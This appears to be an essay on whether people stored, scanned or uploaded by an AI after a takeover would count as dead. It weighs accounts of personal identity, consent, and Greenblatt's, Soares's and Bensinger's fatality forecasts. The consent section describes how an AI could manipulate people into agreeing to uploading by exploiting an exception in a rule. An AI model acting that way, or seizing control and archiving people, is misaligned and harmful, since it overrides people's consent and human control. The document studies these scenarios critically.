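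Under Merkle's criterion, a person might still be alive if an AI preserved their brain well and promptly, but might not be if the brain lay warm for days. Damage comes in degrees, and nobody can yet say how much of it amounts to death. The criterion doesn't settle whether someone is dead if an AI could recover half of their memories.

The two views differ most on scanning. When a machine slices up a brain to scan it, that brain can never work again, so the person is dead under the irreversibility view. But if the scan data are good enough to reconstruct their memory and personality, they are not dead under Merkle's criterion, even though nothing of their body remains.

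Many people will find this hard to accept, because information about a thing is not the thing. Builders with complete plans of a burned church could put up an identical one, but the old church would still have burned. A defender of Merkle can answer that his criterion was meant to show when a patient is beyond help, not to define what a person is. This answer works well for frozen tissue, where the original brain might wake, but for a scan it leaves open whether the person who wakes would be the patient.

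The phrase "in principle" in Merkle's criterion causes another problem. If physical processes never destroy information, as many physicists believe, then the smoke and ash from a cremation still contain a record of the person, and by this criterion nobody has ever died. To avoid this, a defender has to count only information that some feasible technology could recover. The criterion then depends on technology too, although it still doesn't depend on the keeper's intentions.

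The choice of criterion also affects whether an AI that later erased its archive would be killing people. If Merkle is right and the records were good, it would be killing billions, but if the people in the archive were already dead, it would be destroying remains.

### Bodies, lives and memories

If an AI revives a stored person, whether the revived person is the same one who was stored depends on what makes anyone the same person over time. Philosophers have three main kinds of answer to that question.

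On a bodily account, a child and the old woman she becomes are the same person because they are the same material thing. Many who hold this view think the brain is the part that counts. If an AI warmed a vitrified brain and the brain worked again, the original person would wake. A brain fixed with aldehydes is a harder case, but a bodily theorist could accept its revival if machines cut the chemical links one by one, since most of the matter would stay where it was. An emulation would be somebody else because it contains none of the original matter.

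Living bodies constantly replace their molecules, so if being the same person required having the same atoms, nobody would survive for long. The usual reply is that people survive this replacement because it is gradual and happens within one working body, as when sailors replace a ship's planks at sea. This explains survival in ordinary life, but it does not support the survival of someone whose brain a machine has sliced up and replaced with data.

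The philosopher Eric Olson has defended a biological account of survival, on which each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal's life continues. Freezing interrupts the processes that make up a life. Peter van Inwagen, who also ties survival to biological life, holds that a life can resume after being suspended but not after being disrupted. If an AI froze a whole body and successfully warmed it, its life would seem to have been suspended. Fixation looks more like disruption, because the proteins can no longer function.

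This account implies that a person may not survive if an AI saves space by keeping only their brain. A detached brain is arguably no more an animal than a detached liver is. If so, whoever woke after the brain was put in a new body would be a different person from the one who was stored.

Most people's reaction to brain transplants counts against Olson's view that a person survives only as the same animal. If surgeons moved your brain into another body, most people would say you had gone with it. Olson replies that this reaction reflects what people care about in practice, such as memories and character, which could pass to someone who is not strictly the same animal.

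John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that memory and consciousness make someone the same person. The University of Notre Dame lecture slides *Psychological continuity, spectrum arguments, & the possibility of uploading* develop this into the rule that a later person is you if and only if they have the right kinds of psychological connections to you. On this view, any form of storage could preserve a person if it kept enough of their memory and character.

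People who accept a psychological account of survival can still disagree about whether anyone stored as a scan has survived, depending on how they think memories must reach the future. If your memories must get there through the continued existence of your brain, then freezing might preserve you but scanning would not. If any reliable process is enough, an accurate emulation made from a scan would be you.

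Copying creates the most serious problem for psychological accounts. An AI could start two emulations from one scan, with the same memories and equally good claims to be the original. They would lead separate lives, so they would be two people, and the original cannot be identical to both. Bernard Williams made the general argument about duplication in the 1950s.

A common reply is to add a rule that you survive only if you have exactly one successor. But then an AI could end your existence by starting a second copy in a distant data centre, without affecting the first. David Lewis suggested instead that there were two people all along, who shared a single body and history until the copying. His view is consistent, but it means the number of people alive today depends on how many copies somebody makes later.

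### Parfit's teletransporter

Derek Parfit thought these puzzles showed that people were worrying about the wrong thing. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he imagines a machine on Earth that records the exact state of all his cells while destroying his body. It sends the information to Mars, where another machine builds a perfect replica out of new matter. The replica remembers stepping into the machine on Earth and feels as if he has travelled.

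Parfit then changes the story. A newer machine records him without destroying him, so he can talk to his replica on Mars. But the machine has damaged his heart, and he will die within days. In this version it is hard to believe that the replica is Parfit, although it is just like the one in the first story.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is that someone in the future has enough of your memories, intentions and character, connected to yours by some cause, whether or not that person is you. He argued that being destroyed and replicated is about as good as ordinary survival, even if the replica is not strictly you. He thought this also held with more than one successor. If surgeons put each half of his brain into a different body, neither person would be him, but he would lose nothing that matters.

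On Parfit's view, freezing and scanning people for an AI's archive are much less different than they seem. A scanned person would have most of what they could reasonably want if an accurate emulation later ran, but a record the AI never used would be worth nothing to them. Parfit's view also weakens a possible objection to keeping backups, since a second copy would not deprive the first of anything.

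The strongest reason to reject Parfit's view is that a man with a few days left to live is not much comforted by the thought of his replica on Mars. Parfit replied that the man's dread comes from believing in a deep further fact about who one is, such as the presence of a soul, and that there is no such fact. He admitted that this was hard to believe, but he found it consoling. People who believe in souls have no reason to accept his reply, and they would make up a large part of any archive that included everyone.

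### Chalmers on gradual and destructive uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers applied these arguments to uploading. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) distinguishes gradually replacing parts of the brain from scanning the brain and loading the result into a computer. A summary on the website of IEET, an emerging-technology think tank, uses slicing and mapping the brain as its example of destructive uploading, and an AI might use the same method on a population.

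Chalmers's argument against surviving destructive uploading begins with a scan that leaves a man named Dave unharmed, after which a digital Dave starts running. Most people would say that the biological Dave is the original and the digital one is somebody new. Destroying the biological Dave does not seem to turn the digital one into him. The conclusion is that a person who goes through destructive uploading dies.

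His argument on the other side begins with gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do the same job. It is hard to believe that he dies in any particular month, so after 100 months he should still be alive, with a wholly artificial brain. Now suppose the surgeons replace 1% each day, and then 1% each second. It is hard to say at what speed Dave would stop surviving, and the fastest version looks very similar to destructive uploading.

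Chalmers considers gradual uploading the safest kind and would be willing to undergo it himself, but he is less sure that a person would survive scanning. He also has to assume that a computer could be conscious, and he defends this by imagining surgeons gradually replacing a person's neurons with computer components. If consciousness faded during the process, the person would keep insisting that nothing had changed, which Chalmers finds implausible. Critics reply that simulating a brain need not produce consciousness, just as a simulated storm does not make anything wet.

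Some philosophers think a person could survive gradual uploading but not scanning. *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading* defends this position by appealing to immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier state directly brings about its own later state. Replacing one neuron in a working brain preserves this kind of causation in the brain as a whole. Destroying the brain and building another from scan data does not, because the first brain affects the second only through a file.

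Others doubt that the path matters so much if both procedures end with exactly the same artificial brain. History does matter for some things, since a perfect forgery of a painting is still a forgery. It is less clear that history matters in this way for people, and the argument has not moved much past this point.

An AI in a hurry could not gradually upload a population, because each person would have to be kept alive and looked after while machines worked through their brain. But if the AI vitrified people and later learned to warm them safely, it could upload them gradually then. Scanning them instead would remove that possibility, so vitrification is much better than scanning for someone who thinks that only gradual uploading preserves a person.

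### What the scanned person would experience

Much of the disagreement is about what a person should expect to happen to them. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that being destroyed and copied would feel no different from stepping through a doorway. He argues that experiences cannot differ without a physical difference to cause it. In his view, people who expect oblivion are imagining themselves as a ghost attached to one particular body, even if they don't believe in ghosts.

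A reader objected that if a scanner left him unharmed, he would walk out having noticed nothing, and would not want to be killed afterwards just because a copy existed. Bensinger answered that the copy would also remember entering the room, and would suddenly find itself somewhere else. On Bensinger's view, both futures belong to the person who went in, so the reader's experience of walking out is what the view predicts for one of them.

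Bensinger's answer addresses the reader's memory but not his fear of dying. If a scan leaves the original alive, he can still die, and the copy's survival will not change what happens to him. Destructive scanning avoids this objection only because no original is left to raise it. Destroying a brain is also a physical difference, and the two sides disagree about whether it can end a stream of experience.

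The accounts give these results for three kinds of revival:

| Account | The AI warms the original brain | The AI repairs a fixed brain | The AI runs an emulation from a scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body or brain | Same person | Probably the same person | Someone else |
| Organism | Same person if the whole body was frozen, doubtful if only the brain was | Probably someone else | Someone else |
| Mind, through the same brain | Same person | Probably the same person | Someone else |
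| Mind, through any reliable cause | Same person | Same person | Same person, if there is only one |
| Parfit's view of what matters | As good as survival | As good as survival | About as good as survival, even with several copies |

All of these results assume that the record is accurate. An emulation that had lost the person's memories would not count as survival under any account in the table.

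Philosophers are divided on whether a person could survive being scanned and recreated, and more expect death than survival. David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey had 1,785 respondents, though not all of them answered every question. About 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological account of identity, 19% towards a biological one, and 15% towards some further fact. When asked about replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation, about 54% leaned towards calling it death and 28% towards survival. For Parfit's teletransporter, 40% said death and 35% survival. The extra pessimism about emulation may reflect doubts that a computer could be conscious.

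There is less evidence about the general public. *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* (Michael Laakasuo and colleagues, 2018) reports four studies with 952 participants in total. Participants familiar with science fiction tended to approve of uploading more, and those more sensitive to sexual disgust tended to condemn it. The studies were mainly about moral approval, so they don't show how many people would expect to survive uploading.

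### Consent

An AI that archived people would be acting without the consent of most of them. This would be wrong even if everyone survived and woke up content. Someone who secretly sedated a neighbour for a year and woke them in perfect health would still have wronged them.

Philosophical discussions of cryonics usually concern volunteers who are about to die. In *Cryoethics* (2009), David Shaw considers the likely loss of friends and family, the expense, and the chance of never being revived. He concludes, with an argument like Pascal's Wager, that refusing might still be imprudent because a dying person risks little and could gain a great deal. A healthy 20-year-old taken by an AI has perhaps 60 more years to lose, so this argument is not a reason for them to accept storage unless the AI would otherwise kill them.

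Greenblatt thinks an AI might follow a rule against unwanted uploading, with an exception for cases where there are no better options. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* described how an AI could exploit this exception by manoeuvring people into a choice between dying, living at some modest standard, and being uploaded to a life a thousand times better. The commenter expected most people to choose uploading on reflection, but thought this was "pretty ambiguous consent at best".

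Doctors treat unconscious accident victims without asking because they assume the victims would agree. That is a poor model for an AI that archives people in an emergency it caused. A robber who shoots someone is not their rescuer, even if driving them to hospital afterwards saves their life.

Approval after revival is also weak evidence. If the emulation is a different person, its approval cannot count as the original's consent. Even if it is the same person, the AI controls the computer it runs on and could run many copies and keep only those that approved, or alter a copy until it approved. A fairer test would be whether the person would have agreed before the scan, fully understanding what would happen and without being threatened. An AI could try to predict this, but nobody in storage could check its prediction.

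### Lost years, lost relationships and an AI's world

A common view, defended by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, is that death is bad because it deprives people of the good life they would otherwise have had. Storage does not necessarily do this. If an AI freezes a 30-year-old for 300 years and she then lives for another 50, she may get as many years as she would have had anyway. An 85-year-old with heart disease might get far more. Anyone the AI never revives loses as much as if they had died on the day they were captured.

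Much of what people value in their lives depends on a particular time and place, so years lived after revival may not replace the years lost in storage. A mother who wakes after three centuries may have missed none of her daughter's childhood if the AI stored and revived them together, but she would have missed all of it if the daughter had gone free. A scientist might wake to find that machines had already answered her questions.

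Archiving everyone could be kinder to relationships than ordinary cryonics, because a cryonics patient expects to wake among strangers while an archived population could wake together. That advantage would disappear if the AI revived only a sample. Suppose it woke one person in a thousand at random. Someone with 100 close friends and relatives would have about a 90% chance of finding that none of them had woken:

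0.999^100 ≈ 0.90

Being revived by an AI after a takeover would be much weaker evidence that the world was good than being revived by a human society. Cryonics advocates sometimes tell people who fear waking to a terrible future that a society willing to revive them would probably be decent, since it would have to be rich and care about strangers. An AI might instead revive people because it was curious or had found a buyer for them. They would wake without political power and perhaps with no way to leave.

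Whether waking would be better than never waking depends mostly on how the AI treated the people it revived. Many people have valued their lives under governments they did not choose, and an AI could provide more comfort than any government has. But an AI that treated revived people well could later stop, and they could do nothing about it. Someone who refused storage because they could not know how they would be treated would not be making a mistake about personal identity.

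### Greenblatt's definitions

These distinctions affect how many people a forecast counts as dead. In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt estimates that a misaligned takeover would kill about 50% of people now alive in expectation and would have about a 25% chance of causing human extinction. The extinction figure is roughly the sum of three causes: 15% from industrial expansion, 5% from the takeover itself and 4% from AIs that actively want to kill people. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die on average, which contributes about 25 percentage points to the 50% total.

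Greenblatt counts an upload as survival if the person consented or would be fine with it on reflection. Otherwise he counts it as death, even if the person objects only because they strongly dislike what happens to them afterwards. His idea of death therefore depends partly on how people feel about the outcome. If eight billion emulations were running and all of them rejected what the AI had done, he would count humanity as extinct, but if they all came to accept it, he would count none of them as dead.

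The definition is useful for forecasting how badly things go for people, but Merkle's criterion and the accounts of identity are about whether a person has survived. A person could survive as an emulation and hate it, and a contented emulation might be a replacement for someone who has died.

In the comments, Greenblatt raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill more than half of people, or do something about as bad to them, from about 25% to 35%. He also put the chance of something effectively like extinction at 25%, and attributed much of the change to uncertainty about what counts as extinction. He seems to have meant extinction from industrial expansion, which he had originally put at 15%. If so, and if his other estimates stayed the same, the overall chance of extinction would rise to about a third.

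### Whether to call it death

Soares prefers the ordinary meaning of "death". In the comments on *But why would the AI kill us?*, he wrote that any plausible continuation of humanity after an AI takeover would involve something he counted "pretty squarely" as death. He accepted that people might turn up later in rescue simulations or after aliens restored them. But he saw no need to add a caveat, because most people believe in some kind of afterlife and still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

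He returned to the subject in 2025, in response to Greenblatt's post. He expected most ways of selling stored people to aliens to involve a step that most people would call death. He also thought such cases stretched the concept of death, because an AI might sell the same person several times, or a buyer might start running them billions of years later or distort their mind before restoring them.

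In the earlier thread, a participant who appears to be Shulman argued that the wording matters because most people care more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies. Telling them that death is nearly certain when it is not would mislead them, much like saying that missing a climate target will soon kill everyone. Soares disputed that his wording was misleading, but agreed that "humanity will die" would be the wrong phrase for a humanity confined to the solar system.

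The commenter who raised the problem of ambiguous consent thought that most fully informed people would not call uploading death, but expected most people with their current beliefs and values to find it more like death than not, or to be unimpressed by arguments to the contrary. The commenter suggested an online poll, but nothing in the exchange indicates that anyone ran one. Philosophers' answers to the PhilPapers survey suggest that the commenter may have overestimated how many informed people would regard uploading as survival, though few of those philosophers will have considered uploading as the alternative to being killed.

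Bensinger believes people can survive through copying, but he still describes a takeover that leaves only stored people as killing everyone. He says he would not be comfortable saying that AI is going to kill everyone if he thought it likely to leave a few people biologically alive, but he does not make the same exception for people who are only "information-theoretically revivable". He thinks there is about a 50% chance that an AI would store no brain-states in the long term. If it does store them for trade, he gives less than a 1% chance that it meets willing aliens and that the trade leads to a flourishing human civilisation. His estimates imply up to about a 50% chance that some people are not dead by Merkle's criterion, but less than about a 0.5% chance that trade leads to a good future for humans.

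The size of this effect in any forecast depends on how often the AI archives people. Suppose that after a takeover a typical person faces the following chances, which are purely illustrative:

- 30% that the AI kills them and keeps no usable record
- 20% that it stores them well and never revives them
- 15% that it stores and revives them, and they accept this on reflection
- 5% that it stores and revives them, and they reject it
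- 30% that they go on living in their own body

| Rule for counting deaths | Who counts as dead | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning, as Soares uses it | Everyone the AI kills or stores | 70% |
| Greenblatt's definition | Everyone except those who live on or accept their revival | 55% |
| Merkle's criterion | Only people without a usable record | 30% |

The same forecast therefore produces death rates of 30%, 55% and 70%. Greenblatt says counting all uploads without informed consent as deaths would make little difference to his numbers, because he thinks keeping people physically alive would take only slightly more resources. In an earlier discussion, he said he expected at least some people to be alive in the normal sense in most worlds where AIs take over. The definition of death would matter much more to a forecaster who expected an AI to freeze people instead of keeping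 them alive.
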